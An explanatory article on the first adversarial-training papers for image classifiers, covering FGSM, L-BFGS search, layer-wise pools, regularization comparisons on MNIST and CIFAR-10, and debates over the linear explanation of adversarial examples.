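# Adversarial training in the first adversarial-example papers: data augmentation, regularization and false robustness

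## What does it mean to train on adversarial examples?

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model on inputs that an algorithm has altered slightly to raise the model's error, with each input keeping its original, correct label. Two papers on image classifiers brought the method into deep learning. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that changes too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate network mislabel any image they tried, and they mixed altered images into the training of a small network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the first paper's slow search for alterations with one fast calculation and gave altered and clean images equal weight in training. Both papers presented the method mainly as a way to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary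 images, though later researchers have mostly treated it as a defence.

### Classifiers, losses and two gradients

An image classifier takes in an image as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible label. The training experiments in both papers used MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the classifier receives 784 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns ten probabilities, one per digit.

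*Maxout Networks* (Goodfellow, Warde-Farley and colleagues, 2013) reported a test error of 0.94% on MNIST, or 94 wrong answers on the 10,000 test digits. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. The result is for the "permutation invariant" version of MNIST, in which the model may not use the layout of the pixels, so shuffling the 784 positions in the same way in every image must make no difference to the method. As *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015) explains, this rule excludes convolutional networks, which look for local patterns in an image, and geometric distortions of the training images. With convolutional layers allowed, the maxout design reached 0.45%, less than half the error.

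A classifier's output for an image depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, which Szegedy and colleagues used for several experiments, has 89,400 weights on MNIST. Adjusting them requires a measure of how wrong the network is on a given image, called the loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

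A gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each of a set of numbers rose a little. Training holds the image fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the 89,400 weights, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss also depends on the image, so one can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input. This gradient has 784 entries, one for each pixel, and shows which pixels to darken or lighten to make the network more wrong. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the weight gradient, gives the input gradient too. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, notes from an MIT lecture, Belyaeva, Chung and Finalyson (2018) describe training as a search for the weights that minimize the loss, and an attack as a search for the change to the input that maximizes it.

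### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

In both early papers, an adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, later argued in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) for a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not the attack succeeds. If only successful alterations counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition. To measure this rate, called the adversarial error, researchers run an attack on every test input and count how many of the results the model gets wrong. The adversarial error is meaningful only when reported with the name of the attack and the limit on it. The clean error is the error rate on the same inputs without alteration.

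The limit matters because without one an attacker could draw a 7 over a 3. Szegedy and colleagues set no limit in advance and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They measured size by the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy instead set a perturbation budget, ε, and allowed any change that moved no pixel by more than ε. This limits the max norm, also called the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel.

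The L2 and max norms can rank the same changes to an image in opposite orders. Goodfellow (2018) compared MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair from different classes, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart in the L2 norm. Random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel, which leaves a digit recognizable, moved an image by 4.8. By L2, that 4 is therefore closer to the 9 than to a noisy copy of itself. The max norm gives the sensible order, 0.3 for the noise and at least 0.76 for a change of class, because it limits how much an attacker can change the few pixels that turn one digit into another.

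How large ε can be depends on the images. For photographs, the 2014 paper demonstrated the attack with an ε of 0.007, the size of the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. For MNIST it used 0.25, a quarter of the full range, on the grounds that each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and that people can easily read the altered digits. In both cases, ε has to be small enough that people would still recognize what the image shows, because each altered image keeps the label of the original.

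Attacks differ in how thoroughly they search within the budget. A one-step attack computes the input gradient once. The standard one is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from the 2014 paper, which shifts every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. An iterative attack takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The standard version, projected gradient descent (PGD), also moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit before the next step. PGD takes more computation but usually finds inputs with higher loss, because FGSM uses only the gradient at the starting image, which may be inaccurate near the edge of the budget.

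Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against worst-case adversaries. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model, often a substitute the attacker has built, and uses them against another. Szegedy and colleagues discovered that this works. They trained two networks of the same shape on separate halves of the MNIST training set and altered test digits until the first network misclassified all of them. The second network misclassified only 5.9% of these digits. When the researchers made the alterations about 50% larger, its error rose to 43%, whereas random noise of the same size produced an error of 2.7%.

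Adversarial examples are studied because deliberate alterations can cause errors that random noise does not. In another of the 2013 experiments, alterations averaging 0.058 per pixel made a network misclassify its entire training set, while Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors. Random tests measure how a model behaves on average and can miss rare failures completely. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, a failure that a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching.

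### Overfitting and the usual remedies

The network in that noise experiment got every training digit right and 1.64% of the test digits wrong. This gap between training and test error indicates overfitting, meaning that the network has fitted peculiarities of its training set that do not carry over to new images. A regularizer is anything added to training to reduce error on unseen data, even if it raises error on the training data. The early papers compared adversarial training with three existing regularizers.

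Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. Szegedy and colleagues penalized the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a coefficient λ. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy compared their method with L1 weight decay, which instead penalizes the sum of the absolute values. A λ that is too large stops the model from fitting even its training data. When Szegedy and colleagues raised λ from 0.0001 to 1 on a simple linear classifier of digits, test error climbed from 7.4% to 20% and training error to 21.2%.

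Dropout switches off a random set of the network's units each time a training example comes up, so every step trains a slightly different, thinned-out network. Predictions use the complete network with its weights halved, which approximates an average over all the thinned ones. Maxout was designed largely to get the most from dropout, and in the original maxout experiments dropout cut the validation error on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, by more than a quarter.

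Random noise, the crudest of the three methods, changes each pixel by a random amount during training in the hope that the network will learn to ignore small differences. It is a useful control for adversarial training because both methods can change images within the same limit, but only adversarial training uses the model to choose the changes.

### Two kinds of data augmentation

Adding noise to training images is a form of data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies that keep their labels. More commonly, the alterations are ones a camera might make, such as shifting the image a few pixels, cropping it or mirroring it. A picture of a frog still shows a frog after these changes, and a network trained on shifted copies is less likely to misclassify an off-centre frog in the test set. The gains can be large, as when adding shifts and mirror images reduced the maxout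 network's error on CIFAR-10 from 11.68% to 9.35%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also considered adversarial training an unusual form of data augmentation. It adds inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in how the model makes decisions, whereas ordinary augmentation adds inputs like those expected at test time. Szegedy and colleagues had already argued that ordinary deformations are statistically inefficient because they are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training. They wanted a process that adapted to the model's current weaknesses, and they compared it to hard-negative mining, a computer vision practice of finding examples the model gets wrong and emphasizing them in the next round of training.

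The procedures differ in what they minimize. Below, L(θ, x, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on an image x with correct label y.

| Procedure | What training tries to make small |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | the average of L(θ, x, y) over the training set |
| Ordinary augmentation | the average of L(θ, t(x), y) over the training set and over random transformations t |
| Adversarial training | the average, over the training set, of the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) that any change δ within the budget can produce |

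Adversarial training uses the change to each image that raises the loss most, whereas data augmentation averages the loss over many changes. Finding that worst change exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, so in practice an attack approximates it. Each step draws a batch of training images, runs the attack on them against the current weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images under their original labels. This adjustment changes which alterations do the most harm, so the next batch needs a fresh attack. The 2014 version gives equal weight to the loss on the clean images and the loss on the altered ones.

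Shifting and cropping can't be used on permutation-invariant MNIST, but adversarial training can, because computing the input gradient doesn't require knowing how the 784 pixels are arranged. That made it a convenient place to test adversarial training as a regularizer, though it is not obvious that the method should work as one. Training on inputs that never appear in the test set could correct a flaw that also causes ordinary mistakes, or it could use up the network's capacity on a problem that is absent from the test set.

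### Accuracy and resistance

Adversarial training can serve two aims, lower error on ordinary inputs and resistance to an attacker, and the early papers did not keep them separate. The abstract of the 2014 paper reports a reduced test error on MNIST. Resistance to attack comes up later, as something the same network had "also" acquired. Success at one aim is not evidence of success at the other. Goodfellow (2018) cited the 2014 result as a case in which a defence improved test accuracy, but added that the strongest defences since then tend to reduce it. NIST likewise says that adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean data.

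When robustness conflicts with accuracy on clean inputs, the better model depends on how often attacks will occur. Goodfellow compared a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large benchmark, with a defended version that was more robust but less accurate on clean images. He calculated that, if all errors are equally bad, the defended version is better only when adversarial examples make up at least about 7.1% of the inputs.

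Each aim needs its own test. Clean error is simple to estimate by counting the model's mistakes on images not used in training. Adversarial error has no equally simple test, because it concerns every alteration within the budget, including those no one has tried. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because it is a poor one, so the measured error is a lower bound that a better attack can raise. Goodfellow pointed out that a defender who can train on the attacks after seeing them usually wins, and that this is "not much more interesting than standard dataset augmentation". It is harder to defend against an attacker who studies the finished model and adapts to it. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, therefore advise researchers to report clean accuracy separately, never to rely on FGSM as the only attack, and not to test a model solely with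 the attack used to train it.

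## How did the 2013 paper train on adversarial examples?

To make adversarial examples for training, Szegedy and colleagues solved a separate optimization problem for each image with the L-BFGS optimizer. This method found an adversarial example for every image they tried, but it was slow, which helps explain why they reported adversarial training for only one small network.

### Searching for the smallest change

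Take an image x and a wrong label l that the attacker wants the network to give it. The attacker looks for a change r, with one number for each pixel, such that

- the network gives x + r the label l, and
- every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

The attacker wants the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that meets these conditions. Each MNIST digit has nine wrong labels and therefore nine such minimization problems.

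The condition on the label is hard for an optimizer to work with. Labels switch abruptly, so a tiny change to the image usually leaves the label as it was and gives no hint of which direction is better. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a term that varies smoothly:

minimize c|r| + L(θ, x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here |r| is the size of the change, and L is the usual loss computed with the wrong label l, so it falls as the network becomes more confident in l. The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalized. If c is too large, the optimizer barely changes the image and the network keeps its original answer. If c is very small, the network gives the label l, but the change is larger than necessary. The best c lies at the boundary between these cases, and a line search finds it by solving the whole problem repeatedly with different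 values. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the aim as finding the c that yields the closest adversarial example.

The 2013 paper describes a search for the smallest c that works. This is correct only if c multiplies the loss instead of the size of the change. Tabacof and Valle (2015) wrote the formula that way in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, when they implemented the attack.

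L-BFGS uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. Such methods often need too much computation to train large networks, but as Tabacof and Valle point out, the unknowns here are pixels, not weights, and an MNIST image has only 784. The loss of a neural network has many valleys as a function of the image, so the procedure finds a small change that isn't guaranteed to be the smallest. If the loss were convex, with a single valley, the procedure would find the smallest change exactly.

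### What the search cost

In their version, Tabacof and Valle started with a tiny constant, doubled it until the attack succeeded, and then repeatedly halved the interval between the largest value that had failed and the smallest that had worked. L-BFGS could take up to 150 iterations for each value, although each run started from the previous solution to save time.

Suppose the search tries ten values of c and L-BFGS takes 50 iterations for each, with one gradient per iteration. One adversarial example then requires 500 gradients. Ordinary training computes one gradient per image in each pass over the data, or 60,000 for MNIST. Making one adversarial example per image would add 30 million gradients, and the network's weights would change long before the pass ended.

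Measured times are consistent with this estimate. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports times on a laptop without GPU support. On a small, fully connected MNIST network, the 2013 method took more than 2 seconds per image and FGSM took 10 milliseconds. On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the 2013 method took more than 50 seconds and FGSM took 180 milliseconds. At 2 seconds each, altering every MNIST training image once takes more than 33 hours.

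The slow search produced much smaller changes than FGSM. On the MNIST network, the L2 norm of the change averaged 12% of the norm of the image, against 39% for FGSM, which limits the max norm and is not designed to minimize the L2 norm. DeepFool, the method that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues were proposing, found similarly small changes in less time. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves to the nearest point where that linear version would change its answer, and repeats. It usually needed fewer than three rounds, took 50 milliseconds on the same network and produced changes averaging 11%. Unlike the 2013 attack, it does not aim for a chosen label.

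### Reasons to expect a benefit

Szegedy and colleagues modelled their scheme on hard-negative mining, which needs examples that the network gets wrong. Their 100-100-10 network, with two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, made no mistakes on its training set. The L-BFGS search solves this problem because it can construct a misclassified image close to any image, including one that the network classifies correctly.

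The 2013 paper also gave evidence that these mistakes were not specific to one network's weights. The researchers computed adversarial examples on six different models and tested each set on the other five. Examples from a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled the 100-100-10 network 20.3% of the time, and examples from the 100-100-10 network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. In a separate experiment, they trained a 100-100-10 network and a network with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units on the same half of the training set. The larger network misclassified 26.2% of the smaller one's adversarial examples, and 98% after the researchers enlarged the alterations.

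From this they concluded that adversarial examples are "somewhat universal", and that feeding them back into training might improve accuracy on new images. The second conclusion does not follow from the first, because two networks can share a weakness to altered digits that is unrelated to their errors on ordinary ones. Also, at their original size, most of the alterations fooled only the network they came from. Experiments were needed to show whether the training helped.

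### A pool for every layer

Finding adversarial examples took so much computation that making a new one for every image at every training step was impractical. Szegedy and colleagues instead kept a pool of adversarial examples, mixed it into the original training set throughout training, and continually replaced a random part of it with examples computed on the current network. This let them reuse each example over many training steps, but some examples in the pool always dated from earlier weights and might no longer fool the network.

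Adversarial training brought an improvement only when Szegedy and colleagues generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer as well as for the images. In the 100-100-10 network, the first hidden layer turns 784 pixels into 100 numbers, and the layers above it form a smaller classifier with 100 inputs. One can attack this classifier in the same way, by looking for the smallest change to the 100 numbers that produces a wrong label. The hidden units were sigmoids, so their outputs lie between 0 and 1, as pixels do. Each layer had its own pool of adversarial examples, which was used to train only the layers above it.

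| Pool | What the search alters | Layers that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 784 pixel values | Both hidden layers and the output layer |
| First hidden layer | Its 100 outputs | Second hidden layer and the output layer |
| Second hidden layer | Its 100 outputs | Output layer |

Training alternated between the layers. Szegedy and colleagues noted that adversarial examples for the higher layers seemed "significantly more useful" than those for the input or lower layers, and left a systematic comparison for later. They did not report the size of the adversarial example pools, the share of examples they replaced each time, or the ratio of adversarial to original data, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess these values.

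Most of what this network learned from was not adversarial examples in the ordinary sense, because an altered set of hidden outputs need not correspond to any possible image. The procedure is more like dropout. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) describes both as adding a vector to a layer's outputs. Dropout picks the vector at random, while adversarial perturbation picks the one that raises the loss most. Dropout is therefore a natural control for the 2013 scheme, since it shows how much of the gain comes from disturbing the hidden layers at all.

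### What the result can bear

The 100-100-10 network trained on the pools of adversarial examples, with weight decay but no dropout, had a test error below 1.2%. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with what the paper calls carefully applied dropout. Dropout therefore gave about three-quarters of the improvement over weight decay alone that adversarial training gave.

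On the 10,000 test digits, these rates correspond to just under 120, about 160 and about 130 mistakes. A different sample would have given somewhat different counts. The standard error of an error rate p measured on n images is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which is about 0.11 percentage points for 1.2% and 10,000 images, and about 0.16 points for the difference between two such rates. The gap of 0.1 points between the adversarial scheme and dropout is smaller than its standard error, while the gap of 0.4 points between the adversarial scheme and weight decay is about 2.4 times its standard error.

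This calculation is too strict in one respect, because it treats the networks as if they had been tested on different digits. Yadav and Bottou (2019) explain in *Cold Case*, a study of the MNIST test set, that a comparison on the same digits depends only on the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. The difference in mistakes is significant at the 95% level if it is at least about 1.7 times the square root of the number of such images. The 40-digit advantage over weight decay passes this test even if the two networks had no mistakes in common. The 10-digit advantage over dropout passes only if the networks disagreed on no more than about 35 digits, which would require them to share nearly all their mistakes. That seems unlikely for networks with different regularizers, but the 2013 paper does not include the image-by-image results needed to check.

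Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs. Szegedy and colleagues reported one figure for each method, with no repeated runs from different starting weights, and did not say how many settings they had tried. They called the evidence preliminary. The results are reasonable evidence that the scheme improved on weight decay, but no real evidence that it improved on dropout. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that nobody had shown that the procedure beat dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark, partly because generating examples with L-BFGS took too much computation for extensive experiments.

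The paper also does not report how well the retrained network resisted attack. This would have been simple to add, because for six other models it gives the average alteration needed to make the model misclassify its whole training set. The same figure for the retrained network would have shown whether an attacker now had to change the images more. Without it, the 2013 experiment is evidence only about accuracy on ordinary digits.

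### Later tests of the layer-wise idea

Nobody seems to have repeated the original scheme, with L-BFGS and a separate pool of adversarial examples for each layer. The closest later work is by Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, who called the 2013 procedure infeasible for even moderately deep networks. Their substitute uses the gradient of the loss at every layer's output, which ordinary training already computes. They stored the signs of these gradients from one batch of images, scaled them, and added them to the layers' outputs for the next batch, which takes almost no extra computation.

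On CIFAR-10, a network with no layers disturbed classified 89.4% of test images correctly. Disturbing only the shallowest layers gave 89.5%, and accuracy rose step by step to 91.3% as the researchers included deeper ones. They considered this consistent with the 2013 observation about higher layers. But each step added layers to those already disturbed, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of disturbing more of the network.

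Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Feature Augmentation and Normalization for Visual Recognition*, compared positions more directly by disturbing the outputs of single blocks of layers and of combinations of blocks. Disturbing the last block worked best, and disturbing several blocks at once lowered accuracy. Their full method, which also adjusts the statistics of the clean features, raised the accuracy of a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 93.59% to 94.82%. Li also found that a fairly deep layer worked best and that disturbing more than one layer helped little. These results support the 2013 remark that higher layers are more useful, but not the practice of attacking every layer. They come from much deeper networks trained on photographs, so they don't establish what happened in a network with two hidden layers.

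There is also some evidence against the finding that altered images alone don't help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took trained networks and gave them five more passes over the training images, slightly altered by DeepFool. Test error fell from 1.7% to 1.5% on the fully connected MNIST network, barely more than the standard error of the difference, and from 22.6% to 20.0% on a CIFAR-10 network, well beyond it. They computed the altered images only once, so their procedure was simpler than the 2013 one.

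Disturbing hidden layers during training seems to give less resistance to attack than FGSM training on the input, even when it gives higher accuracy on clean images. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa compared their hidden-layer method with FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Theirs was more accurate on clean images, at 91.2% against 88.7%, but less accurate under an FGSM attack with an ε of 0.1, at 68.4% against 77.1%. Both were far above the 34.7% of an undefended network under that attack, but FGSM was the only attack in the comparison. Disturbing hidden layers is now used mainly to defend language models, whose input consists of discrete words or word fragments that an attacker cannot change by a small amount. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes "latent adversarial training", which searches for harmful changes to a model's hidden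 states to avoid the heavy computation needed to search over text.

### The "pockets" hypothesis

The 2013 experiments left it unclear why a network that classifies more than 98% of new digits correctly also misclassifies a near-copy of every digit. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would almost never hit. They compared them to the rational numbers, which appear in every interval of the real numbers, although a real number picked at random from an interval is rational with probability zero. In the same way, adversarial examples could lie close to almost every test image and still almost never turn up in a test set. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often such examples occur.

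The comparison with rational numbers cannot be literally true. A network's output probabilities change continuously with the image, so if a wrong label has a strictly higher probability than every other label at one point, it also does throughout some small region around that point. All the images in that region are therefore adversarial too, whereas every interval around a rational number contains irrational numbers. The size of these regions was still an open question.

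Tabacof and Valle measured this by adding random noise to 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers, with 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. Moving every image out of its adversarial region took noise considerably stronger than the original adversarial alteration. The original images were even more stable, and noise as large as the adversarial alteration rarely changed their labels. So random sampling seldom finds adversarial examples, as the hypothesis claimed, but the regions that contain them are not tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues had already rejected the idea of pockets in 2014, arguing that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to their inputs.

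## Why did the linear explanation make adversarial examples cheap, and is it right?

According to the linear explanation, a classifier that adds up many inputs can turn hundreds of tiny changes into one large change in its output. If networks behave roughly this way, an attacker can compute a damaging change from a single gradient, without searching. This method works on ordinary networks, but that does not prove the explanation, which researchers still dispute.

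### Many small changes that add up

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An image x with n pixels gets the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and its label depends on which side of a threshold the score falls. Suppose an attacker adds a change η in which no entry is larger than ε in magnitude. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a classifier should not change its label when ε is below the precision of the data. An 8-bit image, for example, does not record differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range.

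A linear model does not ignore it. The score moves by w·η, the sum of the products wᵢηᵢ. Each product is at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can do this for all of them at once by choosing

η = ε·sign(w)

where sign(w) replaces each weight with +1 or −1. (The 2014 paper prints this formula without the ε, but its result includes it.) If m is the average size of the weights, ignoring their signs, the score moves by ε·m·n. Adding pixels leaves the max norm of the change at ε, but its effect on the score grows with n.

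An MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Suppose a linear model gives each pixel a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1. With ε = 0.25, an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 0.25 × 0.1 × 784 = 19.6. Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.25 at each pixel is just as large, but its effects mostly cancel, so it shifts the score by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.7. The attacker's shift is √784 = 28 times that standard deviation.

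In logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, the score is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a score of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the correct label. The aligned change lowers the score to −9.6, or odds of about 15,000 to 1 against that label. Typical random noise leaves the odds above 10,000 to 1 in favour.

The gap widens with more inputs. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With the same weights and an ε of only 0.007, the aligned change moves the score by 105 and random noise by about 0.27. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "accidental steganography", because the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when the rest of the image is far stronger.

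### One gradient instead of a search

A neural network has no single weight vector to read off, but near any given image its loss has a slope. Write g for the gradient of the loss L(θ, x, y) with respect to the image x. For a small change η,

L(θ, x + η, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + η·g

The weights θ and the label y stay fixed, so the attacker's problem is the same as before, with g in place of w. The best change within the budget is

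η = ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

which is the fast gradient sign method. The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. That sum is the gradient's L1 norm.

For logistic regression, FGSM is exact, meaning it finds the most damaging change within the budget. The score is linear in the image, and the loss, though curved, always rises as the score moves towards the wrong side. The gradient at every image is therefore a positive or negative multiple of w, so the worst change is ε·sign(w), with the sign set by the label. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of them after FGSM with an ε of 0.25.

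For a deep network, FGSM is only an approximation. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay on, the network's scores are an exactly linear function of the image. When a change to the image turns some units on or off, the slope changes too, and the gradient at x may no longer point the right way. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the approximation to hold well enough because designers choose nearly linear units, such as ReLU and maxout, to make networks easier to optimize. For the same reason, people tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the range where a sigmoid is almost a straight line.

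FGSM needs one gradient per image, while the 2013 search needs hundreds. When training also uses the clean image, even that one gradient takes little extra computation, because the backward pass that computes the weight gradient can also compute the input gradient. The main extra work is a forward and backward pass on the altered image, which any additional training image would need, so training takes roughly twice as much computation as usual. Every image can have a new adversarial version at every step, computed against the current weights, which removes the need for the 2013 pools.

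### The evidence from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues treated the success of such a crude attack as evidence for their explanation. They ran FGSM on several kinds of model.

| Model | Data | ε | Error after FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
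| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The softmax classifier extends logistic regression to ten classes and has no hidden layers. It still misclassified nearly all the adversarial examples, so adversarial examples don't require depth. The ensemble and the generative model tested two other explanations. If the errors came from quirks of individual networks, averaging twelve networks should have removed most of them, but it didn't. If they arose because classifiers never learn what real digits look like, a model trained to represent the distribution of digits should have been robust to them, but it wasn't.

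The RBF (radial basis function) network is a useful contrast because it is strongly nonlinear. Each of its units responds only to images near a particular template, and the response fades with distance in every direction. FGSM still caused errors more than half the time, but the network's confidence fell from 60.6% on clean digits to 1.2% on its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this drop in confidence the right response. But RBF units generalize poorly, and when the researchers tried deeper networks with quadratic units, every one that resisted the attack had a high error on its own training set. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

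"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots a maxout network's ten class scores as a single digit, a 4, is moved along the FGSM direction, with ε varying over a wide range of positive and negative values. The scores form long, nearly straight lines, and the network classifies the digit correctly only in a narrow band around the original image. Wrong answers persist over wide ranges of ε, which is good evidence that adversarial examples fill broad regions. The plot is weaker evidence of linearity, because a maxout network is made of linear pieces and its scores along any line must be piecewise linear. The linear explanation depends on how long those pieces are within the attacker's budget, and one plot of one digit cannot establish that for networks in general.

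### Why one network's adversarial examples fool another

Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples computed on one network often fool another, even when the two were trained on different images. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the ability to explain this as the main advantage of the linear view. On that view, the direction of a change matters rather than the exact position of the adversarial example. A change does harm whenever it has a positive dot product with the gradient and ε is large enough, so a direction computed on one network only has to be roughly right for another. If the exact position mattered, the two networks would have to share the same unusual points.

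That does not explain why different models often give the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because networks trained with the methods of the time all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Such a classifier learns similar weights from different subsets of the data, so networks that resemble it should make similar mistakes.

They tested the idea on adversarial examples that fooled a maxout network. A softmax classifier gave the maxout network's wrong label to 54.6% of these images, and an RBF network to 16.0%. These figures mostly reflect how often each model was fooled at all, which works out to about 65% for softmax and 29% for the RBF network. Among images that both models got wrong, softmax agreed with maxout on 84.6% and the RBF network on 54.3%.

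The gap between 84.6% and 54.3% supports the hypothesis, since the linear model agreed more often than the nonlinear one. The RBF network's 54.3% is harder to interpret, though it is well above the 11% or so expected if models chose at random among the nine wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that the RBF network has a strong linear component, because it agreed with softmax about as often (53.6%). But the shapes of the digits could also produce this agreement, since a model that misreads a 4 may be likely to call it a 9 whatever its internal structure. The researchers claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the shared mistakes, and the experiment doesn't support a stronger claim.

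### Is linear behaviour enough?

The 2014 argument contains three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that linear behaviour in high dimensions is enough to produce adversarial examples. The second is that this behaviour is why deep networks have them. The third, implicit in training with FGSM, is that a network stays close to linear while it learns to resist FGSM.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, disputed the claim that linearity is enough to explain adversarial examples. They accepted that the shift ε·m·n grows with the number of pixels, but pointed out that the score w·x grows too. If the weights and pixels keep the same distributions as the image gets larger, the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same, so extra pixels do not help the attacker.

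They checked this by enlarging the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear classifier (a support vector machine) on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the digits misclassified, an attacker needed a change with an L2 norm of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Both norms come to 0.16 per pixel when divided by the square root of the number of pixels. The altered digits looked equally distorted, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

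The result depends on how the extra pixels were made. Tanay and Griffin made them by interpolation, so they carried almost no new information, and the larger weight vector was a smooth enlargement of the smaller one. The score grew in proportion to n because the weights matched the shapes of the digits. If the weights have no systematic relation to the image, most of the terms in w·x cancel, as they do for random noise, and the score grows only in proportion to √n, while the attacker's shift still grows in proportion to n.

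*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) supports this reply for networks at the start of training. It proves that for many standard architectures at initialization, the L1 norm of the input gradient grows with √n, where n is the number of inputs. FGSM's predicted effect is ε times that norm, so it grows at the same rate. The rate is √n rather than n because the weights shrink as n grows. The paper also finds that the average size of a network's gradients closely tracks how vulnerable it is. Whether dimension helps the attacker therefore depends on how closely the weights match the data. They matched it well in Tanay and Griffin's digits, but they don't match it at all in an untrained network.

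Tanay and Griffin's second argument is harder to answer. It describes a linear model that has 10,000 inputs but no adversarial examples. They built two classes of 100-by-100 images, each with random noise in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the left half and to give every pixel in the right half about the same weight. The most efficient way to change its output is to turn the black half white, which also changes the true class. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to change 5,000 pixels by 0.5 each, which leaves a grey half-image that a person would also find ambiguous.

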